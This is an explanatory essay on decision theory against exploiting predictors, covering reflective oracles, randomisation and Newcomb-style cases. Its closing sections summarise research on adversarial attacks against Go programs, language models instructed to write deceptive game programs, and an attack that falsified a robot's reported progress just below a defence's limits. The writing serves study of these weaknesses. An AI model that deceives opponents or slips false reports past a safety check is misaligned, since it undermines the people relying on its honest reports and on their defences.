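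Rock-paper-scissors between two perfect predictors fails the same check. Number rock 0, paper 1 and scissors 2, and count round from 2 back to 0, so that the winning reply to any move is the next number. The players' replies to each other are then A = B + 1 and B = A + 1, which together give A = A + 2. This is impossible, because moving two places round a cycle of three never returns you to where you started. (There is also a shorter proof, which is that both players would have to win.)

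The case is possible if only A predicts. B chooses a move by some procedure that doesn't depend on A's move, and A plays the reply that beats it. Most of the diagonal opponents described so far are possible for this reason. Death has to know which city the traveller will choose, but the traveller only has to know Death's rule, not where Death is. If the traveller also always learned where Death is and went to the other city, no outcome would fit the story.

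Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use a simpler game, matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player predicted the other perfectly, the first player's choice would have to be both the same as the second's and its opposite. This contradiction arises even though only one player wants the coins to differ. If both did, one could show heads and the other tails without contradiction. So to check whether a case is consistent, we have to trace how each player responds to the other, not just look for a contrary agent.

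When neither agent is trying to defeat the other, mutual prediction doesn't require an endless series of models, even if A contains a model of B and B's model of A contains a model of B. Nesov's Python and Java programs, which print each other, show this. The Python program can carry compact instructions for building both texts and put the same instructions into the Java program it prints, so it doesn't need to store a full copy of the Java program with a full copy of itself inside.

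Printing a program is easier than predicting what it will do. Fallenstein and colleagues note that two players who try to predict each other by running each other's code will loop forever. But a program can reason about code without running it. Two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, each find the proof and cooperate. A commenter answered the regress objection to drnickbone's problem in a similar way. All the TDT agents involved face the same problem and must choose alike, so Omega can compare the outcomes if they all take one box and if they all take two.

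### Answering the self-defeating question at random

More computing power won't make the perfect predictors in matching pennies consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, can't in general tell a player what an opponent with the same oracle will do. They describe a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some of these questions at random.

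A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which always returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle's answer, O(M, p), follows three rules:

```
if M returns 1 with probability above p:   O(M, p) = 1
if M returns 1 with probability below p:   O(M, p) = 0
if the probability is exactly p:           O(M, p) = 0 or 1, possibly at random
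```

Now consider a program that asks about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

```
M():  return 1 − O(M, 0.5)
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three possibilities:

- If q is above 0.5, M returns 1 less than half the time. The rules then require the oracle always to answer 0, so q would have to be 0.
- If q is below 0.5, M returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must always answer 1, so q would have to be 1.
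- If q is exactly 0.5, M returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering 1 half the time is consistent.

The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow the rules for every question of this kind, no matter how the programs refer to one another.

Scriven argued that a contrary chooser could falsify statistical predictions too. If the predictor says that he will pick from the first half of his options r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This response has a fixed point, because a prediction of 50% comes true. He could remove the fixed point by always picking from the first half if the prediction is below 50%, and never doing so otherwise. A reflective oracle can handle even this response because it never reports an exact probability. It only reports whether the probability is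 above or below some value, and it can answer at random when the two are equal.

The same device makes matching pennies between perfect reasoners possible. Fallenstein and colleagues have each player use CDT and ask the oracle which act has the higher expected payoff. The players then always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In matching pennies, each shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play. In the discussion under a post by Fallenstein, a participant conceded that such agents defect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and said this was not meant as an attractive feature. The oracle makes the players' reasoning consistent, but it doesn't show which decision theory they ought to use.

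Quantum computing has a parallel. Svozil observes in *The diagonalization method in quantum recursion theory* that swapping 0 and 1 leaves an equal quantum mixture of the two unchanged. A contrary program can therefore receive this mixture as a prediction without contradiction. But finding out whether the program halts requires measuring the mixture, which gives either answer with equal probability.

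A reflective oracle also limits what a diagonal opponent can find out. Calls to the oracle are independent, even when two programs ask the same question. If the guesser at the fork uses the oracle to choose between left and right, the walker can learn how likely she is to write "left", but he can't learn which answer she got by repeating her question. Unlike the walker, Death and the seller of the adversarial offer can foresee, always or most of the time, how the decision-maker's mental coin will land.

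## What changes when the decision-maker can randomise

Most of the opponents described so far have to foresee a definite choice. A decision-maker can prevent this if she has private randomness, a source of chance that she can use and the predictor can't foresee. Suppose the guesser at the fork writes "left" with probability q, and the walker can find out everything about her, including q, except how her coin lands. If he goes left with probability r, he avoids her guess with probability:

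```
q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × r
```

If q is 0.6, he should always go right, and he avoids her guess 60% of the time. The best success rate he can get is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is smallest when q is one half. So if she guesses by flipping a fair coin, he succeeds half the time whatever he does, and she wins the $100 the other half, when before she could never win it. With n options, an opponent who has to name her exact choice succeeds one time in n if she picks each option equally often.

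Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to several moves a mixed strategy, and a plan that names one move a pure strategy. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish opponents who can discover only a player's mixed strategy from those who can discover the pure strategy. In their example, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and Alice may inspect it before the game. If the robot draws its move from a random number generator that Alice can't predict, she learns only that each move has a one-third chance, which doesn't help her. If she can predict the generator, she wins every game. Choosing at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, wouldn't protect Bob either, because Alice inspects the robot after he has chosen it. Randomising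 protects a player only if the random event happens after the opponent's last inspection or stays hidden from the opponent.

In the adversarial offer, a buyer can choose a box by secretly flipping a fair coin. If the seller predicted that she would buy one of the boxes, the other contains $3 and she has a 50% chance of choosing it, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If he predicted that she would buy nothing, both boxes contain $3 and she gains $2. She therefore expects to gain at least $0.50, whereas without the coin she expected to lose $0.25. The seller could avoid an expected loss to such buyers by putting less than $2 in each box he fills, but then he could no longer be sure that a CDT agent would want to buy.

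An EDT agent with such a coin tosses it, since tossing is worth at least $0.50 to her and declining is worth nothing. An FDT agent does the same, because the seller can use a model of her procedure to predict that she will toss the coin, but not how it will land. CDT doesn't require this, because a CDT agent values the toss at the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the better box is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she will consider the coin only if she is indifferent between the boxes, and even then she may choose some other way, such as by alphabetical order. A seller who knows this can still take her money. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, it isn't clear that she should be indifferent at all.

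### A coin for sale

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this feature of CDT into an objection. The traveller in Damascus again learns that Death is coming for her, and this time she can go to Aleppo without paying. For a small fee d, a merchant offers her a coin whose outcome even Death can't predict. If she buys it, she goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Survival is worth 10 to her.

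| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stays in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buys the coin (average) | 5 − d | 5 − d |

Let x be a CDT agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going there is worth 10 × (1 − x) and staying is worth 10 × x. These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which beats the coin's 5 − d, where d is the fee. CDT therefore never recommends buying the coin, however small the fee. An EDT agent expects almost nothing from either city, because Death will almost certainly have foreseen her choice, so she will pay any fee up to nearly 5. Ahmed thinks buying the coin is obviously right and concludes that CDT is false. Soares and Levinstein also treat the case as a counterexample to CDT.

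Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the calculation but denies that buying the coin is the only rational choice. If the traveller deliberates as Joyce and Arntzenius describe, she ends up evenly divided between the two cities and certain not to buy. William Harper, another causal theorist, held that an agent in this state has reasoned herself into becoming a chance device. She then already has for free what the merchant is selling. Lu adds that she could also toss the penny she would have paid the merchant.

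This is a good reply if Death can't foresee the free device either. Ahmed's case assumes that he can, but Lu doubts that anyone could explain how. Death might fit a statistical model to the traveller's past behaviour, but she has never been in this position before. He might simulate her reasoning from her beliefs and desires, but that would take him only as far as the even division, since her final pick will seem random even to her. This second argument is weaker than the first, because something can seem random to her and still have a cause, as the mental coin in Soares and Levinstein's version does, and a detailed enough simulation of her brain would reproduce it.

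Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the penalties he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads her face and muscles as she runs up. She should use the gadget at the last moment because this stops him from reading her, and CDT also recommends this. In the second case, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would now give her only the scar, and that Death resembles this second goalkeeper.

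But in the second case, a kicker who doesn't use the gadget still scores only 1% of the time, while one who uses it scores about half the time if the goalkeeper can't foresee what it will do. Anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem will probably want her to use it in both cases, so the comparison mostly restates the disagreement over that problem. Lu admits that causal theorists will fare badly against Death if the case is coherent, but blames the situation, as one might if a demon punished everyone who deliberated like a causal theorist. Death is less selective than that demon, however, because he would be just as likely to kill an EDT agent who for some reason refused the coin.

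A blog post also called *Dicing with death*, by a self-described friend of CDT, asks what exactly Death can foresee. The post supposes that a CDT agent ends up undecided and that something in her, here called the tie-break, then settles the matter. The average results are:

| Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
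| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The post counts the first two rows as wins for CDT. That seems generous to CDT, because the comparison assumes that an EDT agent can't choose to rely on her own tie-break. If she could, she would rely on it in both rows and also average 5.

The third row is Ahmed's case, and the post argues that CDT does not recommend indecision there. It uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent compares each option with the value of her present state of mind. Death can foresee the tie-break, so remaining undecided means certain death and is worth 0, while each city seems to her to be worth 5. She should therefore stop being undecided. But if she becomes surer that she will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and if she becomes sure that she will buy the coin, going straight to one of the cities looks better by the amount of the fee.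 None of these states of mind is stable, so CDT endorses neither a choice nor indecision.

The post's author finds this awkward but not absurd, and supposes that the merchant wants the traveller's arms in exchange for the coin. EDT recommends buying the coin as long as losing her arms is less than half as bad as dying. A traveller who is sure she will buy it can see that Death's location doesn't depend on how the coin lands, so she would have the same even chance of surviving if she walked straight to Aleppo and kept her arms. The author suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule picked the state of mind with the highest value, she would decide to buy the coin.

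Without such an extra rule, none of these versions of CDT recommends paying. That is not a fault if she has a free source of randomness as good as the merchant's coin. If she doesn't, almost everyone who refuses the coin dies, while half of those who buy it live. A causal theorist can reply that each survivor would also have survived, and saved the fee, by going straight to the same city. That is true if we hold Death's location fixed, but the same reasoning leads people to refuse the coin, and almost all of them die.

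### Opponents that watch for the coin

Tossing a coin works because the opponent can't predict how it will land. But Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why the decision to toss a coin should be harder to predict than any other, so the opponent may still be able to predict that decision. The seller in the adversarial offer could then leave both boxes empty whenever he predicts that the buyer will randomise.

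This change removes the buyer's gain, but it doesn't guarantee the seller a profit. A CDT agent buys in the original offer because she knows that at least one box is full. If she now thinks the seller probably expected her to toss a coin, she will think both boxes are probably empty and keep her dollar. Ratificationists could recommend tossing a coin in the original offer, but they can't after the change, because a buyer who is sure she will toss it now expects empty boxes and would rather buy nothing.

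The simplest way for the seller to make a reliable profit is to watch whether the buyer uses a coin to choose a box, and empty the boxes if she does. Her act then causes the loss, so CDT takes it into account. She would expect to lose about $1 by tossing a coin, so no CDT agent will do it. She then faces the original offer again, in which one of the boxes always looks worth buying, and loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine the seller watching for an actual coin, or detecting the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They see no reason to call this less realistic than predicting her choice. They also outline a more complicated scheme in which the seller only has to predict whether she will toss a coin. If he expects a toss, he leaves both boxes empty. Otherwise, he offers larger prizes the more likely she thinks it is that both boxes are empty, so that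 one box still looks worth buying.

### Ten boxes and one prize

An opponent who knows an agent's probabilities may not need to know how her coin lands or whether she has tossed it. In the second problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, for example, Omega presents ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, one of which contains $1,000,000. The player may take only one. Omega has repeatedly simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem and put the money in the box that this agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the lowest-numbered one.

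A TDT agent's probabilities of choosing each of the ten boxes add up to 1, so her probability of choosing the least likely box is at most 10%. That box holds the money, so she can't do better than a 10% chance of winning. She reaches this limit by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes are then tied, the money is in box 1, and her average winnings are $100,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow the same reasoning, take box 1, and win $1,000,000 for certain.

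The argument does not depend on TDT. If XDT gives its followers any set of probabilities over n boxes, they win at most one time in n, while a rival who knows those probabilities wins every time. By adding boxes, the setter can bring the followers' chance of winning as close to zero as he likes. More options would help a decision-maker who was hiding from an opponent, but here she has to find money the opponent has hidden, and more boxes make that harder.

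The rival's certain win depends on the tie-breaking rule. If Omega settled ties at random, the money would be equally likely to be in any box, and nobody could do better than the TDT agent's 10%. The rival also loses its advantage if Omega only counts how often each box comes up in its simulations. In a thousand runs of an agent who chooses evenly, some box will almost always come up least often by luck, and the rival can't tell which. For the rival to be sure of winning, Omega has to work out the exact probabilities from the agent's program. The rival has to know them exactly too, because a tiny bias in the TDT agent's randomising could move the money to another box.

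### The 1 − 1/n theorem

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Lê Nguyên Hoang proves a similar result about the actual decision-maker instead of a model of her theory. He divides her into an epistemic system, which forms her beliefs, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system assigns a probability to each choice the decision system might make. Hoang calls a choice counterfactually bad if she expects a higher reward given some other choice, which is the comparison EDT makes. She must give every choice a probability above zero, because the expected reward given a choice with zero probability is undefined.

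The theorem says that for any number of options n, there is a decision problem in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad choice. The proof again uses n closed boxes:

- She is certain that Omega knows her data and her prior beliefs, so that it can calculate how likely she thinks she is to take each box.
- Omega puts a reward of 1 in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of 1/n or less, and nothing in the others. There must be such a box, because n probabilities that were all above 1/n would add up to more than 1.
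- She can do the same calculation, so she knows where the reward is. Taking any other box is therefore bad by her own standard.
- She gives the winning box a probability of at most 1/n, so she gives the bad choices at least 1 − 1/n between them.

With ten boxes, she is at least 90% confident that she is about to make a mistake. Resolving to take the winning box doesn't help, because if she became confident that she would take it, its probability would rise above 1/n and Omega would have put the reward somewhere else. Hoang notes that the bound falls only slightly if she is nearly certain, rather than certain, that Omega knows her data and prior beliefs.

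The theorem concerns what she expects to do, and she may be wrong about that. Her decision system might always take the winning box, while her epistemic system, which can't fully inspect it, still gives this a probability of 1/n. She will fail as often as the bound suggests only if her beliefs about herself are well calibrated. The theorem also doesn't show that a follower of another theory would do better, since Omega fills the boxes according to each agent's own beliefs. And the theorem doesn't apply when the reward can't depend on what the agent believes about her own choice. Hoang gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that is outside its environment, so nothing there can examine it. He thinks this makes AIXI unrealistic as a model of agents that are part of the world.

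### Penalising a whole distribution

The comments under *Identity and quining in UDT* discuss whether a decision theory can escape diagonal cases by randomising. One commenter complained that we can make any algorithm look bad by imagining a world where a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run it. The post's author replied that this punishes the algorithm itself, whatever it decides, and offered a version that depends only on decisions. Omega simulates an XDT agent and penalises the player if her choice matches the simulated one. If XDT is deterministic, its followers are always penalised and everyone else can avoid the penalty. If XDT has its own random bits and picks each option with equal probability, all players run the same risk, so nobody does better than its followers.

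A commenter called V_V objected that Omega can predict the probabilities too, and could penalise any particular distribution. The author answered that this depends on whose distribution Omega measures. If Omega runs many copies of the player and penalises her when their choices follow a distribution it has announced, such as fifty-fifty, she can use a different one. If Omega instead measures XDT's distribution, and penalises her according to how likely XDT was to make the choice she made, then XDT can again give each option equal probability, and everyone does equally well.

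The author then described a harder problem that combines the two. Omega measures the distribution of choices made by copies of the actual player, along with XDT's distribution, and penalises the player if the two closely match. A player who randomises as XDT prescribes will match whatever the distribution is, while a follower of some other theory can choose a different one. Fresh coin tosses don't help the XDT follower, because Omega compares the probabilities, not the results.

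The proposed solution is a random password that the agent's builder gives her before Omega copies her. All her copies have it, but Omega can't use it. The proposal doesn't include a worked example, but we can suppose there are ten options and she uses the password to pick one. Her copies then all choose the same option. Omega's model of XDT doesn't have her password. If it draws a new password on every run, its choices will be spread over all ten options, while her copies' choices are all the same. If it keeps one password of its own, its choice will match hers only one time in ten.

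V_V replied that this "defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor". The author disagreed, because the theory can still handle Newcomb's problem. This seems right, since Omega can run a copy of the player in that problem, password included, and see what she will do. The password hides her choice only from a predictor that models her theory but not the player herself. It doesn't help against an opponent that runs a copy of her and puts the money in the box the copy doesn't choose, because she will make the same choice as the copy. She needs a fresh coin flip there, whose result her copies don't share.

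V_V's objection is stronger against the assumption that the password stays secret. If Omega could extract the password from one of the copies and give it to its model of XDT, the two distributions would match again. The author replied that the aim is to find a theory that does best in as wide a natural class of problems as possible, and that this use of randomness still leaves a wide class. That aim is reasonable, but the reply excludes the problem V_V had in mind instead of solving it.

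Private randomness can also harm a decision-maker who would gain from being predicted. In a trust game described by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot before deciding. If the inspection reveals exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if she refuses to lend. If it reveals only probabilities, Bob is tempted to send a robot that sometimes defects. After paying for the inspection, Alice will lend if the robot cooperates at least five times in six, the rate at which she breaks even on the loan. If Bob sets the robot to that rate, she can't recover the $2,000. She therefore doesn't inspect, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend.

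Kovařík and colleagues find that inspection can help again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, with less to gain and less to lose. In the equilibrium they describe, Bob mostly sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, because below that rate Alice would switch to partial trust, which is worse for him. He sometimes sends one that always defects, but if inspection is cheap enough, he does this so rarely that both still profit.

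### Which cases survive

Private randomness defeats an opponent that has to predict the result of a particular choice, but not one that responds to the decision-maker's probabilities, to her use of a coin, or to what her theory permits. The table assumes that she has a free, fair source of randomness and is willing to use it.

| Case | What the opponent responds to | Effect of private randomness |
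|---|---|---|
| Guessing game; Nesov's two boxes | Her predicted choice | She averages $50 instead of nothing |
| Death in Damascus | Her predicted choice | She averages $499.50 |
| Death on Olympus | Her predicted choice | She averages at least $500 |
| Adversarial offer | Her predicted choice | She gains at least $0.50 |
| Offer from a seller who watches for coins | Whether she randomises | None |
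| Ten boxes | XDT's probabilities | XDT's follower wins at most 10% of the time |
| Combined problem | Whether her probabilities match XDT's | None without a shared password |
| Skalse's two boxes | What XDT permits | None |
| Anti-Newcomb problem | A simulated XDT agent's choice | None |

If the CDT agent in Death in Damascus can toss a coin that Death can't foresee, her mistaken estimate of $499.50 becomes correct, because she averages that amount wherever he is. EDT and FDT also lose their advantage in Death on Olympus. Tossing a coin between the two cities is worth $500 if Death is in either of them and $1,000 if he is on the mountain, so a CDT agent who tosses does at least as well as the EDT and FDT agents who climb the mountain.

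Randomising doesn't help in Skalse's problem, because any chance of taking the opaque box is enough to empty it. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the opaque box is full with probability q if XDT takes one box with probability q. But an XDT follower who makes her own independent draw still averages $1,000 × q less than a rival who always takes both boxes. She can match the rival only by setting q to zero, which means always taking both boxes and getting $1,000.

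## Where real opponents predict and exploit a decision-maker

The seller in the adversarial offer can make a steady profit because the case has four features:

- He predicts the buyer's choice better than chance.
- He gains when she loses, so he has a reason to look for buyers like her.
- He acts on his prediction before she can see what he has done and respond.
- She can't use private randomness, and she doesn't walk away.

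We can look for the same features outside thought experiments. A CDT agent is free to leave the seller but never wants to, whereas many real targets can't leave. Newcomb's predictor lacks the second feature. The third matters because the decision theories mostly agree when either side sees the other's move before choosing.

A commenter discussing Nesov's two boxes said that opponents who predict and exploit a decision-maker come up constantly in ordinary life. A thief guesses the combination of a safe, tries it, and takes the money if he is right. Pursuers guess which way a fugitive will run and post guards there. These opponents have to guess without seeing what the target chose, so they profit mainly from people who could randomise and don't. If the owner of the safe picks a six-digit combination at random, each of the thief's guesses has one chance in a million of being right. If she picks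 a date from the past hundred years, he has only about 36,500 combinations to try, and if he knows her birthday he may need only one.

### What an exploiter has to do

In *Diagonalization*, Habryka lists three things an exploiter needs to do in any realistic case. It has to gather information about how its target works and build a model of the target. It has to get predictions from the model, usually by running it many times. And it has to find inputs that reliably make the target do what the exploiter wants, given that the target can see what the exploiter does. The thief can skip the last step because he only has to guess a choice the owner has already made, but a con artist needs it because he makes his money by getting the victim to do something.

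Habryka describes defences against each of these steps. A target can remove the exploiter from its surroundings, which makes the target harder to model. It can act erratically, so that the exploiter must run its model many more times to predict it. Or it can ignore information sources the exploiter controls, which makes it harder for the exploiter to find an input that works.

One commenter objected that acting erratically can mean two things. The target might use a hidden source of randomness to do as well as possible in the worst case, or it might do whatever the exploiter seems not to expect. The second approach backfires against an exploiter with a complete model, because the surprising act will be the one the exploiter wanted. The commenter advised anyone facing such an exploiter to do nothing where possible and otherwise to stick to a protocol. Hackers look for odd states in which a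 computer misbehaves, and social engineers persuade people to break the rules, so a target that does only a few things gives them fewer ways to exploit it.

That advice seems right if the opponent wins by steering the target, but it is bad if the opponent only has to guess what the target will do. If the guesser at the fork adopted a protocol of always writing "left", the walker would beat her every time by going right.

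Another commenter thought ignoring information was cruder than necessary. A target could reason about the exploiter without watching it, or use an observation to settle one question without letting it affect other decisions. Habryka also thought the model fits reality rather messily. It contains only two agents, so it leaves out the auditors and allies that real targets rely on. It also treats the conflict as zero-sum, so it can't represent anything the target might gain outside the conflict.

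### Pennies, serves and penalty kicks

Engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines in the 1950s that played matching pennies against people and won whenever they correctly guessed the player's choice. David Hagelbarger described the first in *SEER, A Sequence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). The machine looked for patterns in how people responded to winning and losing, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. That is a small advantage, but a machine guessing at random would win that often in fewer than one in a billion series of that length.

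Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memorandum, *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*. His machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether she had switched her choice between them. For each situation, it recorded whether she had then switched or repeated her choice the last two times the situation arose. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted she would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random.

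This rule can outguess people who don't know it, but a player who knows it and keeps track of the machine's memory can simulate the machine and act as a diagonal agent. Suppose she has switched the last two times a certain situation came up. The machine predicts another switch, so she repeats her choice and wins. Its memory of that situation now contains one switch and one repeat, so next time it guesses at random and she wins half the time. If she repeats again on that play, the machine will then predict a third repeat, and she can switch and win. By alternating in this way, she wins three plays out of four on average.

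Professional athletes are harder to predict than the visitors who played these machines. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied first serves in ten matches between top tennis players. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has little time to react. A server who mixes the two directions correctly wins equally often with each, since otherwise the server could gain by using the better one more often. Walker and Wooders compared the two success rates in 40 sets of data, one for each server on each side of the court in each match. Chance alone should produce a difference significant at the 5% level in about two of the 40 sets, and they found such a difference in only one.

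However, the servers' choices weren't perfectly random. They changed direction more often than they would have by tossing a coin, and a receiver could in principle exploit that pattern. The test could also have missed small differences in success rates, because each data set covers only part of one match.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found even closer agreement with game theory in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), a study of 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. The kicker and the goalkeeper have to choose a side at about the same time, because the ball reaches the goal too quickly for the goalkeeper to wait. Kickers find it easier to shoot to one side, their natural side. Their success rates were:

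| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 93% | 70% |

With these success rates, a kicker in equilibrium should shoot to the weaker side 38.5% of the time, and a goalkeeper should dive there 42.0% of the time. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices didn't depend on their earlier ones, so an opponent who studied a player's past penalties would have learned the player's probabilities but not the next choice.

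Goalkeepers have a strong motive to predict where a penalty will go and no time to wait and see, but professional penalty takers seem to have learned to randomise well enough that goalkeepers gain very little from predicting. This is a problem for cases that stipulate that the decision-maker can't randomise.

### Programs trained to beat one Go program

The clearest experiments on exploitation concern KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat it. An adversary couldn't read KataGo's internal settings, but it could run KataGo's neural network on any position. It used the network to estimate KataGo's reply to each move it considered. KataGo stayed fixed during training, so the adversary could keep looking for positions that KataGo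 handled badly.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateur players can beat both adversaries, since neither plays Go well in general.

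This case meets all three of Habryka's requirements. The adversary can get information about KataGo, predict its replies, and find sequences of moves that lead it to blunder. But the case differs from the box problems because Go has no hidden moves. KataGo sees each of the adversary's moves before replying, and it loses because it misjudges the position. A player with perfect judgement would not need to randomise in Go, but the guesser at the fork still would.

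Defending a program against one known attack turns out to be much easier than defending it against the next. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small fraction of its training games from positions that featured the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original ring adversary. But further training brought that adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
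- Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games against it when it used 512 steps of search per move.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Ring attacks beat this program too.

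The defences made exploitation take more computing power but did not prevent it. For the second defence, *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 steps of search. The final attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search and still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps, although its training used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender's. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI, notes that attacks on the defended programs need more computing power than attacks on the original.

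### Opponents that read or inspect each other's programs

The games between programs described earlier assumed that each player could read the other's source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative names from the code, and 84% after they also scrambled the variable names. Models did significantly worse on programs that used random choices, as expected if randomness protects a player from prediction.

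In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 played each other for ten stages. At each stage, each model wrote a program that played ten rounds of a game and received the opponent's code as input. Before writing, each model could also read its opponent's program from the previous stage. Some models had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

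The models responded to each other. After the first stage, a separate model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of their strategies as independent of the opponent's last program. In a coin-collecting game, one of the deceptive players wrote a program much like the opponent sketched earlier. The program listed its own possible moves, simulated its opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

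The deceptive players attempted exploitation more often than the others and were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players mostly stopped analysing code and settled on simple programs that copy the opponent's last move, which are hard to exploit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that models may have learned such strategies from their training data, and that real opponents will rarely have complete access to each other's code. Stronger models are also available now than the ones they used, so the results are better evidence that exploitative opponents can exist than of how well they can do.

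Attackers may do better in settings where the target has to leave some input open. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents attacking and defending a humanoid robot revised their programs in response to each other's earlier versions. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacked runs failed to reach the goal. With a defence, the robot reached it in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks known to work on an undefended robot. Some later attacks stayed just inside the defender's limits. One falsified the robot's reported progress slowly enough to stay below the speed that the defence would reject. This is an instance of Habryka's third step, because the attacker found an input that the defender's rules would accept.

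Attackers often don't need to predict what a defender will do. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacks and repairs software over 576 rounds. When the defender goes first, the attacker sees the repair and looks for a way around it. This is a realistic model of an attack on published software, but the attacker has the same easy task as the light box, which is to act against an answer it has already seen.

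| Case | Predicts better than chance | Gains from the target's loss | Acts before the target can respond | Target can't randomise or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safes and escape routes | If the target is careless | Yes | Yes | Can randomise |
| Penny-matching machines | Yes | Only points | Yes | Can do both |
| Serves and penalty kicks | Barely, if at all | Yes | Yes | Can randomise |
| Go adversaries | Yes | Yes | No, the moves are visible | Can't leave, and randomising wouldn't fix its judgement |
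| Models that read code | Yes, in many cases | Slightly | Yes, within a stage | Can randomise |
| Attacks on repaired software | Doesn't need to | Yes | No, it reacts to the repair | Can't leave |

None of these cases has all four features. The opponents that predict best tend to face targets that can observe them, and opponents that have to commit in advance face targets that can randomise. The seller in the adversarial offer combines advantages that these real opponents have separately. Nothing obviously prevents a real opponent from combining them too, especially against a program it can copy and run.

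### The argument that decision theories could be weak points

The losses in the Go experiments came from poor judgement of positions. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that a very capable AI system could also lose because of how it makes decisions. He defines an "Achilles heel" as a lasting weakness that designers could introduce through design or training, and that causes failures in unusual situations but has little effect on performance elsewhere. His examples include using CDT and using a form of reasoning that accepts the worthless proofs described earlier.

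His example for CDT is a repeated game. In each round, Omega puts $3 in the box it predicts the agent won't take and a loss of $1 in the other. As in the adversarial offer, a CDT agent always finds one of the boxes worth taking, so it plays whenever it can and loses $1 each time.

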